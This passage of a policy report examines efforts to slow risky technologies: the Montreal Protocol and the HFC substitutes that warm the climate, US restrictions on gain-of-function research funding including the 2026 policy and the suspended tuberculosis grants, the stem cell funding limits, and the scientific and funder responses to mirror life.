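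The negotiators also had to keep companies from moving CFC factories to countries outside the treaty. They barred member countries from importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later from exporting CFCs to them. The restrictions extended to products such as refrigerators. A factory in a country outside the treaty would lose most of its foreign customers, and countries that stayed out would lose more trade as others joined.

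Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India to join, as both expected hundreds of millions of their citizens to buy refrigerators. They joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes in developing countries. Countries still bargain hard over its budget. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, though it is less than three-fifths of the panel's lowest estimate.

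### Patents and papers on substitutes

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) uses patents and scientific articles to dispute the common account that countries signed the Montreal Protocol because substitutes were already available. If that account were right, the treaty would have done little to bring substitutes forward.

To estimate how the 1987 Montreal Protocol affected research, Dugoua compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone depletion. Trends that affected both groups, such as general growth in chemical research or patenting, should not distort the comparison. In an earlier version of the study, she found that after the protocol was signed, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. The 400% increase means that substitutes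 received five times as many patents as they would have on the comparison group's trend.

The comparison can't by itself separate the effect of the Montreal Protocol from other influences specific to ozone-related chemicals in those years. The discovery of the ozone hole and the prospect of American regulation would both have encouraged the same research. Some of the increase may therefore be due to the wider campaign against CFCs, of which the Protocol was the central part. Patents and articles are also a better measure of research effort than of whether the substitutes work in products such as refrigerators.

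Even so, an increase of this size suggests that companies still had to turn their candidate molecules into finished products. Chemists had known of HFC-134a for decades, but nobody had a cheap way to make it in bulk, enough evidence that it was safe to breathe, or a lubricant that would mix with it inside a compressor. The substitutes were near-ready in that companies knew which chemicals to investigate, but the research still took years.

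Dugoua's result also bears on a pessimistic prediction from game theory, that countries make environmental agreements only when compliance is cheap. Compliance with the Protocol turned out to be cheap, which is consistent with the prediction, but if the agreement induced the innovation that lowered the cost, the low cost was partly a result of the treaty. In that case, an economist who looks only at the final cost will underestimate what the treaty achieved.

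### DuPont's change of position

The American chemical company DuPont, which sold CFCs under the brand name Freon, made about half of the American supply and a quarter of the world's. In the mid-1970s it publicly disputed the ozone warning, but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It spent several years looking for substitutes, then largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely.

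In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs, saying that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified them. It still considered a full phase-out unwarranted. In early March 1988, when three US senators reminded the company of its old promise, its chief executive refused to stop making CFCs. The NASA-led panel reported less than two weeks later, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

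The announcement went further than any law then required. Admirers of DuPont treat it as a model of corporate responsibility, while others see a commercial calculation. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests helped shape the treaty. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make, while the substitutes were harder to produce and would sell for more. A company with a large research department could therefore expect to profit from a ban.

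Commercial interest alone doesn't explain why DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade. The threat of regulation fits the timing better, because the company's research started after the 1974 warning, faded when the threat receded and resumed when it returned. By 1986 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and obtained a timetable for a decision on CFCs. DuPont faced possible American limits that wouldn't bind its European rivals, so an international treaty was much better for the company than an American law alone. Commercial interest probably explains the kind of regulation DuPont supported more than its decision to accept regulation at all.

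It is hard to tell how much responsibility contributed to DuPont's reversal in 1988. The new evidence clearly affected the timing, since the company changed its position within weeks. But DuPont could act on that evidence at modest cost because the Protocol had already limited its competitors and created customers for its substitutes. In 1980, without such rules, it had let its research on substitutes lapse.

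### Favourable conditions

Few industries are as easy to regulate as CFC production was. Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and a small number of large chemical firms supplied most of the rest of the world, so regulators could limit production at the factory instead of policing every refrigerator owner. The producers were also diversified. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, for example. These companies were well placed to win the market for substitutes, whereas a coal mining company can't easily become a solar manufacturer.

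The costs and benefits also favoured regulation. The refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so consumers hardly noticed the change. The EPA calculated that the skin cancers avoided would justify large cuts by the United States even if other countries did nothing, so the country had much less reason than usual to wait for others. The parties allowed exemptions where substitutes were lacking, such as for the propellant in asthma inhalers. A standing panel of technical experts, many from industry, advised on which uses could switch and when, which made governments less likely to set an impossible deadline and then abandon it.

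### Substitutes that warm the climate

The Protocol specified which chemicals to phase out but left the choice of replacements to the market. Many manufacturers first adopted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and then hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and barely affect the ozone layer. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

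The switch still reduced warming at first, because the CFC that HFC-134a mainly replaced is several times worse for the climate. But in 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and partly because people were buying more cooling appliances. At that rate, consumption doubles in five to seven years. Without new limits, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

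Lack of foresight only partly explains this. Scientists knew that such gases trap heat, but governments were concentrating on ozone, and HFCs suited companies that already made fluorine compounds. Hydrocarbons, which have little effect on the climate, were another possible substitute. In the early 1990s Greenpeace worked with Foron, an East German manufacturer, on a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons. The large appliance makers had worried that hydrocarbons are flammable, but many soon adopted the design. A rule that penalised warming as well as ozone loss might have brought this substitute forward sooner.

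In 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended the Protocol to HFCs, although these gases do not deplete ozone. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 80–85% from their baselines, rich countries by 2036 and the rest by 2045 or 2047. The Ozone Secretariat expects this to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. So far 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The original treaty had no provision for substitutes that caused a different kind of harm, but it gave the parties a working institution for dealing with them.

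### Illegal production

Because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere and have no natural source, scientists can estimate total emissions from air samples and compare them with what countries report. In 2018 they announced that the concentration of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was falling much more slowly than it would have if production had ended, because somebody was still making it illegally. Axios' *UN report* (2023) describes factories in northeastern China as the main source and says that these emissions have fallen significantly since 2018.

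The episode revealed a weakness in the treaty, since the production had gone on for years in a country that had received money to end it. It also showed that independent measurement can detect violations that do not appear in official figures. The parties are now trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than reported emissions would produce. Monitoring still covers some regions poorly, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties failed at their November 2026 meeting to agree on arrangements for new stations there or on measures against illegal trade.

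### Recovery and the feedstock exemption

Scientists assess the state of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The executive summary of the latest assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. The latest assessment also covers how ozone would respond if people sprayed reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet.

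Individual years are a poor guide to the trend. At its worst, the 2025 ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped the very cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone fastest. The level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air is a steadier guide. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it has fallen since 2000 by about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

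The expected date of full recovery has nevertheless slipped. In 2006 scientists projected that ozone-depleting chlorine would return to its pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they had pushed the date back to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the delay partly to changes in modelling and partly to higher emissions than scientists had expected. Much of the excess comes from chemicals that companies made lawfully, including some still leaking from old equipment.

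Lawful production of ozone-depleting chemicals continues because the Protocol exempts feedstocks, which factories convert into other products, including some newer refrigerants. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected feedstock production to decline and only 0.5% of it to escape, and that both assumptions proved wrong. MIT describes projections in which the ozone layer recovers in 2073 if leakage continues at 3.6%, in 2066 if manufacturers hold it to 0.5%, and in 2065 if they end it.

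## Gain-of-function research: withdrawing government funds

A government can slow research that has few commercial customers by withdrawing its funding, which is simpler than limiting what companies can make and sell, as the Montreal Protocol did. The United States has done this repeatedly with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other biological agent a new or stronger property. These properties include the ability to cause disease, to spread and to infect new hosts, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota.

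*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) notes that "gain-of-function research" includes standard techniques for altering genes to learn what they do, which virologists have used for decades. The public argument is about riskier experiments that deliberately make a pathogen more contagious, more deadly or able to infect new species, and could create a new pandemic threat. A rule against "gain-of-function research" can therefore be very narrow or very broad, depending on how its drafters define the term.

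The risky experiments are meant to protect people. If scientists know which changes let an animal virus spread between people, health agencies can watch for those changes in the wild and start work on a vaccine early. But the laboratory then holds a more dangerous organism than it started with. An infected worker could carry it outside, or the published results could help someone build a weapon. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, acknowledged both the benefits and the risks in a 2014 statement quoted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Spillover is especially hard to avoid here because a single experiment can produce both the protection and the hazard.

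Scientists disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. Gillum and colleagues report that many virologists think strict safety procedures make the work acceptable, given what it reveals about viral evolution and vaccines. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others have argued that the risk is too high even with such procedures, and the ethicist Nicholas Evans argues that no precaution can fully allow for human error. Lipsitch has also proposed safer methods, such as working with less hazardous stand-ins for a dangerous virus, which would replace riskier research much as solar panels replace fossil fuels. Some virologists reply that stand-ins often fail to reproduce how infectious the real virus is or how long it survives.

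### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, after a long controversy over experiments with bird flu, the US government stopped funding new studies that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists to halt existing studies voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). Officials intended the pause to last while they reviewed the risks and benefits.

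The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a framework for reviewing proposals likely to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services weighed the risks and benefits of proposals referred to it before the department decided whether to fund them. The agencies that wanted to fund the work decided which proposals to refer, and they referred only a handful.

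In May 2024 the White House science office announced a broader policy that combined the oversight of enhanced pathogens with separate rules on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could directly misapply to cause harm. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the new policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. Universities had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May, so it never came into use.

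The White House's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), told officials to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries where the United States had little oversight, suspend it at home, and write a new policy within 120 days. The order's stated reasons are that such research could cause widespread deaths, that the Biden administration had supervised it too loosely, and that NIH had paid for life science research in those countries. It also covered research that receives no federal money and the screening of DNA orders.

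The order also presents COVID-19 as evidence of the danger. Its origin is still disputed. Some people suspect an engineered virus, while others think the evidence points to animals. But the case for restrictions doesn't depend on the answer, because a laboratory could cause a pandemic in the future even if none has done so yet.

### The tuberculosis grants

The order's broad definition affected research long before the new policy was ready. In June 2025 NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend other work that met the definition. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, cited press reports that more than 40 awards had been suspended. By its own count, at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis. A year later NIH said that 40 projects remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis,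 according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story.

Experts do not usually consider tuberculosis a likely source of a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. But the order covers research that makes an agent resistant to treatment, and officials had listed 12 of the suspended tuberculosis awards under that heading. Treatment Action Group says that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes behind naturally occurring drug resistance and immune evasion, while others tried to weaken the bacterium. 虎嗅网 adds that some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen.

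The list's length was partly a management decision. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, directed them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the staff's selection inappropriate because the order left final decisions to the coming policy. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

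Pausing every doubtful project is a reasonable precaution if the pause is short. This pause depended on a policy that was issued more than ten months late, and it then continued while agencies wrote guidance on applying the policy. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it does harm even if the studies eventually resume.

### The policy of July 2026

The new rules are the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. They set different conditions for four kinds of research:

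| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, which seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving a listed outcome and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" produce a listed outcome and could seriously harm society | Allowed if a review finds that it is not in the prohibited category |
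| Life science research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky life science research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after officials assess the threat and the institution's safeguards |

The seven listed outcomes come almost unchanged from the executive order: making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or a vaccine against it, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing the hosts or tissues it infects, making hosts more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. The new policy covers any biological agent that could harm people, animals, plants or the environment, whereas some earlier rules applied only to listed pathogens or to those that might cause a pandemic.

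Before applying for federal money, the policy requires the scientist who leads a project to decide whether the work falls into either gain-of-function category and to confirm her answer in writing. If it might fall into one, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution must analyse its risks and benefits before she submits the proposal. A designated official at the institution certifies, under penalty of law, that every application is accurate. If a funding agency is interested in a project that might fall into either category, the scientist and committee must also write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the experiments out of the prohibited category.

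These documents go to a single national review body, whose members include biologists, doctors and experts in biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, and it can audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work, as 虎嗅网 reports. This is only partly true, since the agencies set up the review body, government officials may sit on it, and the agencies still make the final funding decision. But the body must publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year, which should make the recommendations harder for an agency to ignore quietly.

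A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current U.S. federal funding immediately and become ineligible for new life science funds for up to five years. Funding agreements must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a false certification could lead to a lawsuit for triple damages. If an experiment unexpectedly enters the prohibited category, the scientist must stop and notify the authorities within 24 hours, and she can lose her funding for failing to recognise the change, even if the mistake was honest.

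The exemptions are limited and sometimes unclear. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Projects that respond to a declared emergency or are critical to national security can get a review within 30 days if their benefits exceed their risks. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products and defences against biological weapons. However, its opening section rules out research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks "in any circumstance", while a footnote to the definition says reviewers should weigh the value of medical countermeasures but leaves them free to give it a great deal of weight or almost none.

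The policy is inconsistent about when agencies must publish guidance. One part gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, and another gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, also gives the shorter deadline and says that the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body are in place. It is unclear whether the agencies published the guidance by November.

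### Privately funded work

The funding ban does not stop anyone from doing the same research with private money. Institutions that receive federal life science funds must look for such work among their privately funded projects and report it every year. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although failing to do so may affect their eligibility later. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legal measures.

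This gap is older than the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, no general federal law governs laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers only the possession, use and transfer of certain agents and toxins. When the 2024 policy came out, an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health asked Congress to extend the policy to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funded the work. The 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but the 2026 policy only assigns the question to a working group.

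Reporting by universities still gives the government some influence. A university that depends on NIH grants may prefer to refuse a private donor's money for a doubtful project, because a mistake could cost other departments their funding. A company with no federal grants has no such reason to refuse.

### The dispute over wording

Some of the policy's critics want strong controls. Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible ways of implementing the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the policy's purpose was to put "a chill" on all research related to infectious disease.

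Gronvall's practical objection, 虎嗅网 reports, is that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Under the policy, they must predict it anyway and could be penalized if they fail to notice a dangerous result. A cautious scientist may then avoid a whole subject, including experiments that a well-informed reviewer would have approved. This is a form of the problem Collingridge described, since the government is trying to act early, when it knows least about what the research will lead to.

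The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) objects to both the ban and its wording. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, it says that shutting down the listed categories of research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would prefer the government to invest in safer facilities and training. That would reduce the risk of accidents but do little to prevent the misuse of published results.

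People who apply such rules had similar complaints about the 2024 policy. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop at the University of Nevada, Reno, with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. The organisers recorded small-group discussions and sorted the transcripts by theme. Most participants supported the policy's aims, but they said that its key terms were undefined and that they didn't know how to explain it to scientists. One pointed out that researchers on campus constantly change the host range of common laboratory bacteria, so a literal reading would cover much routine work. Another expected scientists to become "wordsmiths" who described their projects so as to avoid review.

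The organisers had invited the participants through professional networks, and many of the participants would have had to do the extra paperwork themselves. They were discussing a policy that had not yet taken effect, so the workshop is weak evidence of what the rules would have done, though it is good evidence of how the people who must apply the rules understood them. It is still a reason to qualify Lipsitch's A minus, because a policy can be clearer than its predecessors and yet leave a university unsure which projects to report.

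The 2026 policy addresses some of these complaints. It now covers animal and plant diseases, which participants had said received too little attention, and defines a risk mitigation plan, which they had asked about. It also defines research as having "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. But it leaves "substantial risk" undefined, although that phrase helps separate prohibited research from research that agencies may fund after review. The policy still lists changing an agent's host range, but the requirement that the research could seriously harm society should exclude most work with common laboratory bacteria, provided that scientists and reviewers apply it sensibly.

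Some vagueness is hard to avoid. One workshop participant observed that a fixed list of pathogens gives people clear guidance, but they may assume that anything missing from the list is safe. Sandbrink proposes that funders use a misuse score to choose between projects of similar merit, which would make precise definitions less important. A small error in the score would change the ranking of a few projects, whereas an error under a ban can stop a valuable project or let a dangerous one through. But funders using the score would still support a hazardous experiment if its scientific merit were high enough.

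### What happened to stem cell research

The best measurement of a funding restriction's effects comes from human embryonic stem cell research, where the objection was moral. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed, so that the government would not encourage the destruction of more embryos. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) studied how the restriction affected American scientists.

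*Growing Stem Cells* uses citations to measure who was building on the field's earlier discoveries. It applies a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a group that the policy did not affect. A simple count of American papers before and after 2001 would have been misleading because the field was new and growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American scientists wrote 100 papers before a restriction and 125 afterwards, while the comparison group's growth implies that they would otherwise have written 200. Their output rose by 25%, but it was 37.5% lower than it would have been without the restriction.

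The actual shortfall was 35 to 40%, according to a summary by ITIF (2012). It was concentrated between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered even though the federal limits remained. Furman and colleagues found that scientists at elite American institutions and Americans with foreign collaborators drove the recovery. Scientists without these advantages presumably found it harder to replace the federal money.

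A funding restriction can therefore slow a field substantially, but perhaps only for a few years if other funders want the work to continue. Gain-of-function research may have fewer such funders than stem cell research, which patients' groups campaigned for and California's voters backed with $3 billion in 2004. A donor who funded work to make a virus more contagious would get little public credit. The 2026 policy also makes it harder for the field to recover through foreign partnerships, because it bars federal funding for work in countries of concern and requires safety checks in others.

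But leakage would do more harm here than in stem cell research. If stem cell work moves abroad, the original country loses some scientific leadership, whereas a dangerous virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can still cross the border. Participants in the workshop run by Gillum and colleagues worried that American restrictions would push risky studies into places with weaker oversight. The size of the slowdown at home is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the restriction makes people.

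### Whether to slow science as a whole

A government worried about engineered pandemics could consider slowing science much more broadly, since discoveries in many parts of biology might help someone make a weapon. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) examines whether faster science is still desirable given that danger. Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, models a future "time of perils" that begins when scientific progress allows more people to engineer dangerous viruses. Faster science raises incomes and improves health sooner, but it also makes this period start earlier.

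Clancy's preferred estimate is that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the model, if there were no risk to civilisation, the benefits of science would outweigh the costs as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15% of the population per year on average.

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting competitions, and the rest were experts on the risks in question. They debated in groups and could revise their answers. The median expert estimated a 1.22% chance by 2030 and an 8% chance by 2050 that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' figures were 0.25% and 1.5%.

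A rough calculation shows how these forecasts compare with the break-even level. If r is the yearly risk between 2030 and 2050, the experts' figures imply that

(1 − r)^20 = (1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.0122)

which makes r about 0.36%. To raise average deaths by 0.15% of the population per year, such a pandemic would have to kill about 42% of humanity. On the superforecasters' figures, r is only about 0.06%, so average deaths would stay below the break-even level even if every such pandemic killed everyone. Judged by deaths among people alive at the time, slowing science would be a bad bargain on either set of forecasts, unless the experts expect pandemics far deadlier than any in history.

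The answer can change once the model includes the end of civilisation, because that would also destroy the lives of future generations. Clancy estimates that the experts put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times as high as the superforecasters do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want to accelerate science. The superforecasters' figures imply this only for someone who places an enormous value on the future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and regards the tournament as the best evidence available, but such a wide gap between well-informed groups leaves the result very uncertain.

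Slowing science might also prolong the danger. If further research eventually produced good defences against engineered viruses, faster progress would bring the time of perils forward but might also shorten it. Slowing all of science would delay both the hazard and the defences, whereas differential development is meant to change the time between them.

Withdrawing funds only from harmful research requires someone to separate it from useful research. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1955 essay, which Clancy quotes, that the two are so close together that any separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable, for instance if artificial intelligence might soon help to produce better defences. The large benefits of science in his model are also a reason to keep restrictions narrow. Banning only experiments that could start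 a pandemic would sacrifice little of those benefits, but suspending studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis loses some of them while doing little to prevent a catastrophe.

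## Mirror life: scientists and funders act before the technology exists

A mirror organism would consist entirely of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including several who had hoped to make one, warned against doing so. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) notes that the debate over mirror life began before anyone had done a dangerous experiment. By contrast, the dispute over gain-of-function research grew heated only after laboratories had made bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals.

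### Handedness

Many biological molecules have left- and right-handed forms that, like a pair of gloves, are mirror images but not interchangeable. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It would grow just as an ordinary bacterium does if its nutrients were symmetrical or also reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

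In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warn that the danger of a mirror bacterium lies in how it would interact with other organisms. Bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. But immune cells detect invaders largely by the handed shapes of their molecules. The body also has to cut an invader's proteins into fragments before it makes some important kinds of antibody, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked, even without the special adaptations that most germs need to infect a particular host. Many kinds of animals and plants could be vulnerable.

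Outside the body, mirror bacteria would escape the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group behind the warning, calls this "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species, even if they found less to eat than their ordinary competitors. Enthusiasts once saw this isolation as a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book *Regenesis*, by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, proposed mirror life as a contained system that would not affect other life.

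Adamala and colleagues judged that mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments to create. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that a panel of British experts thought it "at least decades away" but could not rule out a sudden breakthrough. Researchers would probably first have to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts, which nobody has managed.

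### How the warning came about

Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out the danger in 1992. In a letter that Smith (2025) quotes in *Opening remarks*, they wrote that anyone planning to synthesise life should "consider these matters in detail before getting started", but few people did. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of basic research, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that everyone there thought the idea was "cool" and that none of them was an immunologist. The NSF funded some early work, and Chinese and German public funders also supported mirror biology.

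In the same year Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's staff had been collecting information on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and one of them had suggested looking into mirror life. Esvelt became alarmed, and in February 2022 he described his reasoning to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman then consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping that they would find one.

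By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that he started "feeling ill" as Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy explained the arguments to him. The group published its article with a 299-page technical report.

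The scientists' change of mind carries some weight because several of them were giving up a research goal of their own. But the funder that started the inquiry was looking for catastrophes, and its staff helped persuade people. Reviews by outsiders are therefore better evidence than the number of signatures.

### What the scientists asked for

Adamala and colleagues recommended prohibiting attempts to create mirror bacteria and asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They opposed new limits on other work with mirror molecules and on most research into synthetic cells.

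The scientists had considered protective technologies and found them inadequate. One safety technology would make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. Evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone could fairly easily engineer it away once the bacterium existed. Defensive technologies include mirror antibiotics and resistant crops, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If no defence would be good enough, the only option left is to delay the hazard.

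Delay also does little harm if a substitute is available. The main practical use of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, and chemists can already make many of these molecules without the bacteria.

### Who paid and who refused

After the warning, members of the group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to support further study and discussion. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Sloan's grant was for scientist-led dialogues on the danger that mirror bacteria might pose, according to the foundation's 2024 grant record, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where several of the authors worked, says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that neither it nor the staff involved received funding related to the research.

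Several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Ornes names the Sloan Foundation among them. Its refusal matters more than one from a foundation outside the field, because Sloan runs a programme on the origins and principles of life that invites proposals on building a live synthetic cell.

British funders have made a weaker commitment, marking mirror life as a risky subject rather than refusing to fund it. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* covers mirror molecules and mirror life. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of research that people could misuse. UKRI also planned to add a question to its application form from early 2026,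 according to its *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*. In January 2025 a British minister told Parliament that UKRI had not funded research directly intended to develop mirror life, as Parallel Parliament's *Molecular Biology* (2025) records, so a refusal would not have ended any existing project.

The US government has gone further with its July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, which withholds federal money from research with dangerous outcomes, including mirror organisms.

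### Conferences and official positions

Scientists discussed mirror life in 2025 at Asilomar in California, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists attended the Paris meeting in June, and many felt that self-regulation was not enough, according to Slashdot's news report *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. In September the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Dialogues Fund and published the proceedings in 2026. The fund and a grant from the National Institutes of Health helped pay for another workshop, run by two American universities, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

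One fund backed many of these events, so the agreement across them is weaker evidence than it appears. Germany's official commission on biological safety provides stronger evidence. It examined the 2024 analysis independently and supported the main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. WHO also considers catastrophic harm plausible, but its statement adds less because it draws heavily on the *Science* article.

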